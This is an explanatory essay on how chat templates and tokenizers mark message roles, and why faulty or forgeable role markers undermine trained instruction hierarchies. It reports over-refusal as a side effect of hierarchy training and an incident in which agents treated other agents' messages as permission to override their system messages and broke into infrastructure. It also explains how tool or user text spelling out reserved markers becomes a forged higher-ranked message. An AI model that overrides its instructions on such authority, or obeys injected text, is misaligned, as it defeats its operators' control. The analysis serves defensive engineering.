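# Faithful role marking in chat templates and tokenizers as a precondition for trained instruction hierarchies

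## What a trained instruction hierarchy assumes about role markers

A chat model works from text that comes from several sources. The company behind an application writes standing instructions, a user types requests, and any tools the model uses return text such as web pages, emails or database records. These sources deserve different amounts of trust, so developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources by whose instructions take priority in a conflict. OpenAI ranks system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the ranking with a maths tutor. The developer message asks the model to help without giving away the answer, but the user wants just the answer to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. A model that follows the ranking starts on the factoring without giving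 the answer.

To apply the ranking, a model needs the source of each message, which it can't observe directly. Its input is a sequence of numbers in which software has marked where each message starts and who wrote it. If those marks are wrong, even a perfectly trained model will follow the wrong source.

### From a list of messages to token ids

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with some content and a role. The role is the source that the application assigns to the message: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. OpenAI (2024) wrote in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, that roles are "always set externally by the application" and determine which messages take priority when they conflict.

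A language model continues a sequence of tokens, so the list of messages has to become one sequence, a step known as serialization. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, each with a number called its id. Serialization usually involves two programs. The chat template, often written in the templating language Jinja, joins the messages into one string with markers between them. The tokenizer then splits that string into tokens and looks up their ids, which are the only input the model receives.

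Most ids stand for ordinary text, but some belong to special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural meaning and no linguistic content. A tokenizer never splits a special token, and each one has a single reserved id. Two of them, BOS and EOS, long predate chat models and mark the beginning and end of a sequence. But according to *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen has no BOS token, and its EOS setting points to the marker that ends a turn, because most software for running models recognizes only EOS as a stop signal.

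"Special" is also a setting in the tokenizer configuration, the files that list a model's added tokens, but some tokens that structure a prompt are not marked as special. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?*, a user posted the 26 tokens added to a Qwen tokenizer, with ids 151643 to 151668. Fourteen have the "special" flag, including the markers that open and close a turn. The other twelve have their own ids but lack the flag, and they include the tokens that wrap tool calls, tool responses and the model's reasoning.

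The following example is slightly altered from a conversation about the weather that OpenAI (2025) uses to document harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. The developer message sets a friendly tone and defines a function that looks up the current weather. The user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco, in Celsius only. The model calls the function, and the application runs it, which returns sunny and 20 degrees. The application then serializes the conversation so far and sends it to the model to generate a reply.

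| Message | Opening markers and header | Content | Closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 200006, the word "system", 200008 | the model's identity, dates, reasoning effort, list of channels | 200007 |
| Developer | 200006, the word "developer", 200008 | request for a friendly tone, function definitions | 200007 |
| User | 200006, the word "user", 200008 | the question about San Francisco | 200007 |
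| Assistant, reasoning | 200006, "assistant", 200005, "analysis", 200008 | a remark that it needs the weather function | 200007 |
| Assistant, tool call | 200006, "assistant", 200005, "commentary" and the function's name, 200003, "json", 200008 | the location | 200012 |
| Tool result | 200006, the function's name and its addressee, 200005, "commentary", 200008 | sunny, 20 degrees | 200007 |
| Start of the reply | 200006, "assistant" | nothing yet | nothing yet |

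The numbers in the table are reserved ids. Id 200006 opens a message, 200008 ends its header and 200007 closes the message. Id 200005 introduces a channel, the label that separates reasoning and tool traffic from answers meant for the user. Id 200003 introduces the data type of a tool call, and 200012 closes the call.

Everything except the reserved tokens is encoded as ordinary tokens, including the role names. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the reply "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight ids: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The word "assistant" in the header before it is 173781, an ordinary vocabulary entry that names a speaker only because it comes right after the reserved id 200006. The role marker in this format is therefore the whole header, made up of an ordinary word and the reserved ids around it.

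The reply depends on the last row. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, warns that some models may continue the user's message if nothing in the sequence opens an assistant turn. A chat model continues whatever document it gets, and it uses the markers to determine what kind of document it is.

### How developers train the hierarchy

Role markers don't give one source priority over another unless a model is trained to treat them that way. Most later work on this training builds on an early attempt from OpenAI. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models often gave an application's own instructions the same priority as text from users and strangers. To correct this, Wallace and colleagues trained models on example conversations made by two opposite methods.

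"The Instruction Hierarchy" uses a method called "context synthesis" for lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A language model writes a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts: write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines. The method then places these parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trains the model to respond as it would if the whole request were in the system message.

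When lower-level instructions conflicted with higher-level ones, the researchers used "context ignorance", which trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs of a text, and the text contains a command to print a greeting. The target answer lists the verbs in that command. To generate such answers for narrow tasks like this one, the researchers added a temporary system message telling the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the model still obeyed the text and trained on the rest without the temporary message. For web browsing, they went further and treated every instruction in a search result as one to ignore.

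They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of the training data, such as injections through tools other than the browser. Merely describing the hierarchy in a system message worked much less well. The training also caused some over-refusal. On two of the tests built from harmless requests that resemble attacks, the trained model refused or ignored more requests than the baseline did.

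OpenAI's more recent training set works by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and gets a reward for good ones. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, first define the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Go through the roles in order, system, developer, user, tool, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role. Then

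Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response lies in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none does.

A lower role can narrow the set of acceptable replies but can't restore replies that a higher role has ruled out. In the weather conversation, the developer's request for a friendly tone leaves many possible replies, and the user's request for Celsius leaves fewer. If the weather service's result included a note asking for temperatures in Fahrenheit only, no remaining reply would satisfy it, so the model should ignore the note. When instructions within a single role conflict, the later one takes precedence, a rule Guo and colleagues state in the prompt for a monitoring model.

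Each training task has three parts: a message from a higher role, an empty slot for a message from a lower role, and a short Python program that checks the response. The higher-role message is deliberately simple ("You must include the word 'kiwi' in your response"), so that a failure reflects how the model handled the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. During training, a second model fills the slot. It tests each proposed message on the current version of the model in training and revises it based on whether the response passes the check, within a fixed number of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the program's results determine the reward. The method doesn't use a language model as a judge because Guo and colleagues found that such judges make mistakes that training could exploit.

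The tasks come in four groups: single constraints, combinations of two to six constraints, tasks where the model must sort or extract from the input in a strict format, and harmless requests written to look forbidden, where refusing counts as failure. Removing the last group lowered the average score on the over-refusal tests from 0.950 to 0.831.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness, the share of conflict prompts on which the response keeps to the higher-ranked constraint, from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test rose from 0.44 to 1.00. People paid to break the models succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the trained version, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version (about 52, compared with 33). The score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. The model also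 did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 0.71 to 0.66. An attacking model that Guo and colleagues trained specifically against the finished version kept getting better at beating it, so the 94.1% figure applies to the attacks in those tests, and other attacks could succeed more often.

IH-Challenge held back one attack for evaluation, in which a user message contains a made-up system message written in plain words. The trained model resisted this attack better than the original model did. The made-up message is worded as if it came from the system, but the role markers show that it came from the user, so the training seems to have made the model more ready to discount the wording. That helps only as long as the real markers still show "user".

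Newer work makes the dependence on markers even clearer. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that IH-Challenge and a similar dataset from Nvidia lack cases in which two messages each set a complete task. They built 9,544 such cases from pairs of text-processing instructions. In one, the system message asks the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response wraps the user's message rather than swapping the case of the system message. They trained models to prefer the right response, then tested them on benchmarks whose conflicts did not resemble the training pairs. The measure was the conflict resistance rate, which is performance with a conflict divided by performance without one. Gemma4-12B-it improved by 19.4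 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 34.3.

Either instruction in each pair can take either role, and swapping the roles changes the right answer. Neither text is more official or more suspicious than the other, so the model can only get the answer right by using the structure around them.

### The assumption, and three conditions for it to hold

Let s be the true source of a message and r the role that its token ids indicate. In every training example above, r equals s, because researchers built the prompts and put each text in the role they intended. A model can learn from these examples to rank messages by r, but not by s, which never appears in its input. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly describes existing hierarchies as assigning privilege by each message's predefined role label, from a set fixed in training. A trained hierarchy therefore assumes that, during use,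 r equals s for every stretch of text and the ids mark the role in a way the model learned in training.

Three conditions have to hold for that.

1. Every message carries its own role and its own boundary.
2. No content can produce a marker.
3. The format in use matches the format in training.

The first two conditions ensure that the token ids unambiguously record the source of each part of the text. The third ensures that the model can interpret that record. The weather conversation, with the Fahrenheit note in the tool result, shows what each condition prevents.

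A trained instruction hierarchy first assumes that role markers show where one message ends and the next begins. If the template has no separate form for tool results and appends them to the user's last message, the user's request for Celsius and the service's note about Fahrenheit end up in the same user message. Because the two have equal rank, the model follows the later one and replies in Fahrenheit. It has applied the tie-break rule correctly to a conversation in which the user appeared to have changed their mind.

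An application can cause the same merger before any template runs. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of a summarizer typically paste the document straight after the instruction to summarize, as one piece of text. They recommend putting the task in the system message and the document in the user message, so that there is a boundary between them. Roles are also too coarse to distinguish a user's request from a stranger's email pasted into it. The email gets the same priority as the user's own words, and no template can change that.

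Some formats come close to the merged case by design. In Qwen's documented format, a tool result appears inside a turn with the user role, and Qwen describes tool results as "special user messages". The pair of tool-response tokens around the result is the only markup that distinguishes a web page's text from what the user typed. Those tokens are among the twelve that lack the "special" flag in the forum listing. A model can learn to rank the text between them below the rest of the turn, but then the ranking of user over tool depends entirely on that pair.

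Now suppose the template is sound but content can produce a marker. The weather service returns text that includes characters spelling out role markers, and the tokenizer converts those characters into reserved ids as if the template had written them. The ids then show a tool result that ends early, followed by a developer message about Fahrenheit. Because the developer outranks the user, the note takes priority over the user's request. This is worse than the merger because whoever writes the content can choose its rank, and the resulting sequence can be identical to a legitimate one. No amount of training on conflicts can help a model distinguish two identical inputs. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) proposes a markup language for prompts whose delimiters come from a separate region of the vocabulary that ordinary subwords cannot compose. The remaining danger is a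 tokenizer that produces the reserved ids whenever content contains the matching characters.

A conversation can also be formatted correctly, but for the wrong model. Suppose somebody serializes the weather conversation with Qwen's template and passes the string to gpt-oss. Qwen's markers are not on OpenAI's list of special tokens for gpt-oss, so the tokenizer would split them into ordinary subwords, and the model would receive no reserved ids. It may well guess from the wording who is speaking. But the user's Celsius would then outrank the service's Fahrenheit only if the guess is right and the trained ranking carries over to guessed roles, which nobody trained it to do. OpenAI says that without the harmony format, gpt-oss "will not work correctly".

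Models built from the same base model can still need different role markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both come from Mistral-7B but use different markers, and Hugging Face writes that they would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

Mismatches can be much smaller than that. Hugging Face warns that some tokenizers add BOS and EOS tokens to text that already has them from the template. In harmony, the model ends its final answer with id 200002, and an application that stores the answer for the next turn has to replace that id with the usual closing marker, 200007. Otherwise, the model receives a history whose message endings differ from the format OpenAI prescribes. It is hard to guess how much harm one wrong ending does, and a user would probably notice nothing.

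### Wrong markers and misread markers

In all of these failures, the software produces token ids that mark the wrong role, or mark the role in a format the model wasn't trained on, and this error causes the model's behaviour. A model can also fail when the ids are correct, by misinterpreting them or giving them too little weight.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Sanjay Kariyappa and Edward Suh, 2026) is about this second problem. They formally describe a conversation as a sequence of messages, each paired with its privilege level, so the level is known from the start. The model can still misinterpret a message. When the user asks for a summary of an email that a tool returns, the email is material to report, but it may also contain a directive that conflicts with the system prompt. According to Kariyappa and Suh, prompt injection succeeds when the model takes untrusted tool content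 for an instruction and lets it compete with higher-ranked constraints. In the weather conversation, that would mean the model replies in Fahrenheit even though the tool result has a proper header and closing marker.

Models misread correct role markers often enough that nobody should treat the markers as sufficient. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found for 14 open-weight models that, in tool and file-writing tasks, a policy prevailed less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when the same text was in a labelled user message.

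The two failures look alike from the outside. Chen and colleagues open their paper with an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override their system messages. Either failure could produce this behaviour. The chat template could place messages from other agents under a role with too much authority, or the model could defer to them even though they were under the correct role.

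The remedies have little in common. More hierarchy training can reduce misreading, as the results from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Qwen3.5-9B show. It does not help when a tool result arrives as a developer message, and would probably make matters slightly worse, since a model that relies more on role markers will also obey a wrong one more reliably. A wrong marker is a bug in a template, a tokenizer or an application, and has to be fixed there. Anyone who runs the model themselves can tell the two failures apart fairly easily by printing the token ids of the conversation that went wrong and checking whether the Fahrenheit note lies between the header of the tool message and its closing marker.

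## Writing a chat template that keeps every role separate

The chat template mostly determines whether each message carries its own role and boundary. It is a short program written for one model, usually with ordinary chats in mind. Applications then send it message lists its programmer didn't anticipate, such as those with a system message halfway through or a tool result without a tool call, and the template handles them in some way even if nobody decided how it should.

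### What a template has to settle

The template for Mistral's first open-weight models, which the company published in a now-deprecated guide to its formats, is very simple. It writes a BOS token and then goes through the messages in order. It puts one marker before each user message and another after it. An assistant message gets no opening marker, only an EOS token at the end. If the messages don't alternate strictly between user and assistant, or if one has any other role, the template stops with an error.

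This template has only two roles, user and assistant, so it has no place for a system prompt or a tool result. It also can't take two user messages in a row. It has no separate marker to open the assistant's turn, because a reply always follows the marker that closes the user's message.

Templates with more roles need a rule for opening the assistant's turn. OpenAI's template for gpt-oss, which mpauly posted in *Eval bug*, a 2025 bug report for llama.cpp, writes the start of an assistant message only if the calling program requests it. *DeepSeek-V4 Encoding*, the vLLM server's code for formatting conversations for DeepSeek's models, adds the assistant marker if the last message came from the user or the developer. When an application ends with a system message, such as a reminder to use Celsius, the code adds no assistant marker, and nothing in the sequence shows that a reply should start.

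### Where Mistral put the system prompt

Mistral's chat template had no system role, but people still wanted to give its models system prompts. Mistral's own library, mistral-common, which converts messages directly to token ids, therefore put the system prompt at the start of a user message, followed by two line breaks. With version 1 of the tokenizer (V1), it used the first user message, and with V2 and V3, the last. This was only a default, and Mistral invited developers to change it. According to Mistral's *Tokenization*, the models that use V1 or V3 range from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410.

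None of these versions puts a marker between the system prompt and the user's words. V2 turned the markers around the user message into control tokens, but the system prompt and the user's words still sit between the same two tokens. In OpenAI's maths tutor example, the instruction not to give away the answer would be one paragraph, and the student's demand for just the answer would be the next paragraph of the same message.

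From such input, a model can't reliably learn to put system instructions above user instructions. Suppose the first message has three paragraphs, A, B and C. The system prompt could be A alone or A and B, with the rest from the user, or the user could have written all three. Mistral-common produces the same token ids in each case, so more training can't help the model tell them apart.

A model could still learn cues that usually identify who wrote a piece of text. With V1, for example, it could learn that the opening paragraph of a conversation, or a sentence starting with "You are", often comes from the developer. But any user can write text like that. A model can still learn to rank the user above tool output, because V2 added tokens for function calls.

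The pasting order makes things worse because Mistral-common puts the user's text after the system prompt. A model that followed Guo and colleagues' tie-break rule would therefore follow the user's text whenever the two conflicted within the merged message. V2 and V3 move the system prompt to the newest message, so under that rule it would at least override what the user had said in earlier turns.

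Other software handled the same models differently. Mistral's published Jinja templates reject a system message, and so does the Mistral template in torchtune, a PyTorch fine-tuning library. In *Update chat_template on tokenizer_config*, a Hugging Face discussion, someone thought that placing the system prompt in the last message was a bug and proposed moving it back to the first. Another participant replied that V2 and V3 do this by design. A third pointed out that the system prompt then disappears whenever the conversation ends with an assistant message. People fine-tune models on such conversations, so they could easily train on examples with missing system prompts.

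Newer Mistral formats have a separate system prompt. Unsloth, a company that repackages open-weight models, publishes an edited copy of the Devstral Small 2507 template that puts the system prompt at the start, between its own pair of markers. If the application sends no system prompt, the template inserts a default one. *Add `mistral-v1`, `mistral-v3`, `mistral-v3-tekken` and `mistral-v7` chat template types* shows that llama.cpp recognizes Mistral's "v7" format by the same marker. Its code also includes an in-between design from Llama 2, where the system prompt has its own markers but sits inside the first user turn.

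Google also added a system turn in Gemma 4. Gemma models up to version 3 had only a user and a model role, and Google stated that they did not support a system turn.

### Roles in five model families

The table compares gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek-V4 with the older Mistral formats. The Gemma 4 entries combine Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* with the template code in jscott3201's *custom_pub_chat_template_gemma4.jinja* (2026), a modified copy of Google's template. None of the copy's five listed changes affects which roles the template accepts. The Qwen entries about system messages are a critic's account, taken from scchow's *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8 (v22.3)*, a repaired template from August 2026 with a list of faults in the official ones.

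| Format | Roles with their own marker | What it merges or renames | What it drops or rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (2025) | system, developer, user, assistant, and each tool under its function's name | writes a first system message as a developer message | drops later system and developer messages and unknown roles; rejects a tool result without an earlier call |
| Gemma 4 (May 2026) | system, user, model, and any other role name the application sends | writes assistant as model and a first developer message as system; puts tool results inside the model's turn | drops a tool result without an earlier call |
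| Qwen 3.8 (August 2026) | system, user, assistant; several system messages at the start stay separate | puts tool results inside a user turn | rejects a system message in mid-conversation |
| DeepSeek-V4 (vLLM's code) | user, assistant, and a "latest reminder" for things like the date | writes system text without a marker; puts tool results and developer messages behind the user marker | drops some developer messages; rejects unknown roles |
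| Mistral V1 to V3 | user, assistant | mistral-common joins the system prompt to a user message | the Jinja template rejects system messages and any order that doesn't alternate |

OpenAI intended the renaming in the gpt-oss row. The template writes the system message itself, and OpenAI says that what most people call the system prompt belongs in the developer message. An application's instructions therefore still rank above the user's.

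When an application sends both a system message and a developer message, the template turns the system message into the developer message. It then processes the rest of the list under a comment that "only assistant/user/tool messages should remain". It has no code for other roles, so the real developer message produces no output and no error. If that message contained the tutor's instruction not to give away answers, the model never sees it.

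The same template allows only one tool call per assistant message. If the assistant message in the weather conversation asks for both the weather and the user's location, the template writes only the first call and puts the first function's name on both results, so the location appears to come from the weather function. Both results still rank as tool output, which limits the damage. The wrong name would matter more in an application that trusts some tools and not others.

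In Gemma 4, the weather service's text appears inside the model's turn, and only the tool-response tokens separate it from what the model wrote. OpenAI's ranking for gpt-oss puts assistant messages above tool messages, so a model trained on a similar ranking would have to give the text between those tokens less authority than the rest of the turn. Gemma's template also copies role names it has no rule for, so a developer message in the middle of a conversation becomes a turn labelled "developer", which Google's documentation doesn't list as a role. The message is still separated from other turns, but nobody outside Google can say what rank, if any, the model gives it.

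DeepSeek-V4 has no marker for the system prompt. This works at the start of a conversation, because the BOS token comes before the system text and the first user marker comes after it. It fails when a system message follows a user message, because vLLM's code adds the system text directly after the user's words. This is the same problem as Mistral's, except that the system text comes last.

Tool results in this format also go in the user's turn. If the user types more after a tool result, the code puts both into one turn, separated by blank lines and a pair of tool-result tags. DeepSeek's description of the format doesn't include those tags in its list of special tokens.

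Developer messages fare worst. DeepSeek reserves the developer role for an internal search agent, and its official API doesn't accept it. vLLM's code does accept it, but in thinking mode, with default settings and no tools, it removes every developer message that comes before the latest user message. If an application sent its instructions as a developer message, followed by a question, vLLM would remove the instructions before the model's first reply.

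vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* notes that DeepSeek's 0813 release comes with Python scripts and no Jinja template, so software that relies on Jinja needs a third-party translation. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF* offers one, which the company tested for equivalence on more than 4,000 conversations. Most templates seem to get much less testing, but these tests catch the cases above only if some of the conversations have roles in an unusual order.

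### What people had to repair

Users of gpt-oss, Qwen and Gemma have published many repairs to the official templates, most of which fix crashes. When a gpt-oss model calls a tool without writing any text, the standard OpenAI interface returns the message with its content set to null. The official template searches that content for forbidden markers and fails, because it can't search a null value. The fix proposed on the page of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* skips the check when there is no content. Its author formatted 49 kinds of conversation before and after the change, and every prompt that had already worked stayed byte-identical. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, by Dimon Dev and Boldariev, fixes the same fault and a crash that occurs when the list of tool calls exists but is empty.

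For Qwen, scchow lists crashes that happen when tool arguments arrive as a string or when the application turns reasoning off. In each case the model gets no input and the programmer gets an error to look up, so no message reaches the model with the wrong role.

Lost or misplaced reasoning is harder to notice. OpenAI's format lets the assistant address the user before calling a tool. In a discussion on the *gpt-oss-120b* page, zhuexe pointed out that the template puts such remarks in the channel for private reasoning. Their rank doesn't change, because they still count as the assistant's words. But in the version that mpauly posted, the template deletes messages in that channel once the assistant has given a later answer, so a plan that the user has read and perhaps agreed to can disappear from the model's history.

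According to scchow, Qwen 3.8's official template has a related fault that puts blank reasoning blocks before the real ones. scchow also says that empty blocks in earlier templates caused over 80% of turns to end too soon, but doesn't describe how this was measured.

Channel errors can greatly reduce accuracy even when they don't affect roles. Under another proposed change, the template for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* would list the "commentary" channel only when a request has tools. With this change, accuracy on one set of Python questions in a function-calling benchmark rose from 1.8% to 36.6%. Someone who saw only the first score would probably have blamed the model rather than the template.

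A few repairs do concern boundaries between messages. In *fix*, lucianommartins proposed changing how the Gemma 4 template handles two assistant messages in a row, because the existing handling left the markers that open and close a turn unbalanced. A turn without its closing marker has no clear end, which directly breaks the first condition.

Repairs can also blur roles that the original template kept separate. Scchow's template merges system and developer messages at the start into one system turn, which gives the developer's text the system's rank. It also lets users set the reasoning effort with a tag in an ordinary chat message. The template removes the tag and writes a fixed instruction about effort into the system message. Text from a user message therefore determines part of the system message, though this is hardly dangerous because the user can choose only among a few harmless sentences.

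### Rejecting, merging or renaming

A template author who meets a role the model doesn't support can reject it, merge it with another message or rename it. Rejecting it alerts somebody to the problem. For example, jscott3201's template for Gemma 4 raises an error when tool arguments arrive in the wrong form. The original template wrote such arguments in a form the model had never seen in training, and because the model usually still gave a plausible answer, people mistook the fault for a weakness of the model. The same reasoning applies to roles, perhaps more strongly, because a reply generated without the missing instruction looks like any other reply.

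Rejecting messages causes problems for people who can't change the application. In *Error thrown by chat_template if multiple system messages (llama.cpp / Huggingface models)*, awijshoff wanted to summarize personal notes with a small local model. The server returned an error because the software sent several system messages, which the model's template didn't allow.

Merging would have helped there, and it is easiest to justify for two system messages from the same application, because they have the same rank. How the messages are joined can still matter. In *Qwen 3 VL System Prompt*, a user reported much worse answers when vLLM received several system prompts separately than when the user joined them with single line breaks. The user suspected that vLLM put double line breaks between them. This is one report about one compressed model, and no one in the thread established the cause. Merging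 messages of different rank, however, removes the boundary between them, and no later step can restore it. Llama.cpp does this for models without a system role so that they at least receive the text.

Renaming a role keeps its messages separate from others but can change their priority. Renaming is harmless when the new name means the same thing to the model, as in Gemma, which calls the assistant role "model". But if a template writes a developer message as a user message, the application's instructions lose their priority over the user's. Writing tool output as a user message is usually more dangerous, because it gives text from a stranger more authority.

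Silently dropping a message or copying an unknown role name has little benefit. Templates seem to do both mainly because no one wrote code for these cases. A final branch that raises an error for any role the template doesn't list takes one line of Jinja, and Mistral's first template included such a branch. An application that needs two system messages can then join them before it calls the template, while its programmer still knows who wrote each one.

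## Converting messages to tokens so that content cannot become a role marker

Even when a template gives every message its own turn, the model can receive the wrong roles. Most software tokenizes the template's finished output, a single string containing both role markers and message text. If a message contains the characters of a marker, nothing in the string distinguishes them from a marker the template wrote.

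### One string or separate pieces

Qwen3 opens every message with a twelve-character marker. Zhan, Song and colleagues point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) that this marker can be encoded either as a single reserved token id or as a sequence of six ordinary subwords. Both decode to exactly the same text, so the request, the prompt and the audit log look the same whichever one the model received, and only the list of token ids shows the difference.

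Whether the model receives a marker's reserved id or ordinary subwords depends on how the software builds the sequence. Usually, the template first writes the whole conversation as one string. The tokenizer then searches this string for entries in its list of added tokens, replaces each one with its reserved id, and splits the remaining text into ordinary subwords. If a tool result contains the twelve characters of Qwen3's start marker, the tokenizer replaces those too, and the model receives a start marker that the template did not write.

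Mistral's library, mistral-common, doesn't search for markers at all. In V1 of the tokenizer, the markers around a user message were ordinary text, possibly three tokens each, and the library encoded them together with the message. Nothing stopped a user from typing them. No tokenizer setting could have helped either, because a typed marker and a real one consisted of the same ordinary tokens. For V2 and later, Mistral added new ids during fine-tuning, and code now assembles the sequence:

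1. the BOS id
2. the id that opens a user message
3. the ids that result from encoding the user's text by itself
4. the id that closes the user message
5. the ids that result from encoding the assistant's reply by itself
6. the EOS id

For the next exchange, the code continues from step 2. Mistral says the control tokens "do not exist in the string spectrum", so if a user types the characters of a control token, the tokenizer encodes them as ordinary subwords. Each marker also now takes one token instead of about three.

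The library provides the protection, so a Mistral model loses it when other software builds the prompt differently. For example, llama.cpp uses a Jinja template to render a conversation with Ministral 3, a later Mistral model, as one string. The control tokens must then be written as text in that string, because the tokenizer can only insert their ids where it finds their characters.

### The comparison with SQL injection

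OpenAI described both methods in early 2023, in a note on ChatML, the format its first ChatGPT models read. In the note, a conversation is a list, and each element is either a plain string or an object that stands for one token. Only an object can produce a marker. OpenAI also shows the same conversation as a single string, calls this the "unsafe raw string" format and warns that it "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax". Rickard (2023) reported on ChatML in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* the day after the API came out, when developers could not yet use the format directly.

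The note compares this to SQL injection, where a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes part of the text as if the website's programmer had written it. Programmers mostly solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Mistral's library separates markers from messages in roughly the same way.

Much open software nevertheless adopted the string form. When a model has no template, llama.cpp falls back on a ChatML template that joins markers, role names and message text into one string.

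The comparison became better known in August 2024 through *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, a post by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. Karpathy ran text containing the characters of the end-of-text marker through the Llama 3 tokenizer with Hugging Face's default settings. The tokenizer turned those characters into the marker's reserved id, 128001, and added an unrequested BOS token at the front. Karpathy proposed abolishing the search for special tokens in text "entirely and forever" and having programs add them only through separate code. Karpathy also guessed, without giving a count, that around half of existing code had related bugs.

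In December 2025, someone also proposed the problem as a new category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw, under the name *Improper Neutralization of Reserved Special Tokens in AI Instruction Streams*. The submission was still in initial review in April 2026. It offers a plausible reason why the bug is so common: developers may think of special tokens as internal parts of the model that users can't enter.

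### What current servers do

Zhan and colleagues tested vLLM 0.11.0 by placing each of six chat and tool marker strings in a user message and in a tool result. In every case, the model received the reserved id.

A later version of vLLM, 0.20.0, fixes a related fault. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), versions before that, starting with 0.6.1, could crash when plain text spelled out the placeholder tokens for an image or video, because vLLM treated the text as real placeholders and looked up picture data that didn't exist. But GitLab classifies the flaw as a missing check on an array index, and adding such a check wouldn't change how vLLM encodes role markers. Anyone who runs a newer version should therefore still tokenize the same conversation twice, once with the model's start marker quoted in a user message and once without, and count the reserved ids. If the quoted marker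 adds one, the server is encoding user text as a role marker.

llama.cpp has built part of a solution. The template engine in its build 7965, from February 2026, can record where each piece of text came from. It flags strings from the message list as input, and when a template puts strings together, the engine keeps them as separate parts with their flags. The output is a list that alternates between template text and message text. The documentation for llama.cpp says that a server can use the flags to decide where special tokens should count.

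The flags have gaps, partly because template authors didn't write with them in mind. Some templates build a marker around the role name sent by the application, and the documentation warns that such markers stop working. Functions that merge several strings into one, such as "join", flag the result only if every string was input. By that rule, a template that joined a tool result to some text of its own would produce an unflagged string, and a marker in the tool result would work as a role marker again.

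In a copy of the llama.cpp source from April 2026, however, the server does not use the flags. The function that applies a template collects the flagged parts and then turns them into one plain string. The server's tokenizing code has a single setting, parse_special, for the whole string. With the setting on, every marker in the prompt becomes a reserved id, including markers in messages. Turning it off makes the template's own markers ordinary text too, so the model receives no role markers. The code always turns the setting on for prompts with images or audio.

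An application can avoid these problems by converting messages to tokens itself. Zhan and colleagues sent their prompts to vLLM as token ids, and llama.cpp's server also accepts token ids in place of text. The application then has to reproduce the chat template exactly, so it risks getting the template wrong instead.

Outsiders can't see the token ids for models that only their developers run. *Prompt injection*, a page in the documentation of the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, states that OpenAI and Anthropic clean up requests on their side but doesn't describe how.

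### The standard option and the tokens it misses

Hugging Face's transformers library has an option to address this problem, split_special_tokens, which is off by default. In a blog post about Karpathy's warning, Simon Willison (2024) reports that the option was added in version 4.32.0 in August 2023. In his example, the characters of the assistant marker for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini normally become the single id 32001, but become six ordinary ids when the option is on.

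tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, has a setting called disallowed_special, which a program can use to reject text that contains special tokens. Karpathy recommends its encode_ordinary function, which treats all text as ordinary.

These options apply to everything in one call to the tokenizer. Turning on split_special_tokens for a finished prompt breaks up the template's markers along with any forged ones, the same problem as with llama.cpp's parse_special. The option only helps if a program encodes message text separately from the template's text. The library's function for converting whole conversations, apply_chat_template, offers no protection because it renders the conversation to one string before tokenizing it. Willison thought the function should handle this correctly, but wanted confirmation.

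Even a program that encodes messages separately can miss some markers, because split_special_tokens only breaks up tokens that the tokenizer configuration declares special. Other added tokens stay whole, and in many models these include the tokens that mark tool calls, tool responses and reasoning. Developers probably leave them undeclared because software often deletes special tokens from a model's output before passing it on, and a tool call without its markers would be hard to recognize.

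To find out how common this is, Zhan and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. They encoded the string of each added token with and without the option. If both encodings gave the same single id, the option had no effect on that token. They then sorted these tokens by function, since model families use different names for tokens that do the same job.

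Zhan and colleagues counted a token only if someone could get it into the prompt through a message. They rendered the prompt with and without the token's string in a message, and checked that the token's id appeared only when the string was there. This test excludes tokens that the template writes anyway. An outsider could add extra copies of those too, so the census gives a lower bound on the number of tokens that can be inserted through a message.

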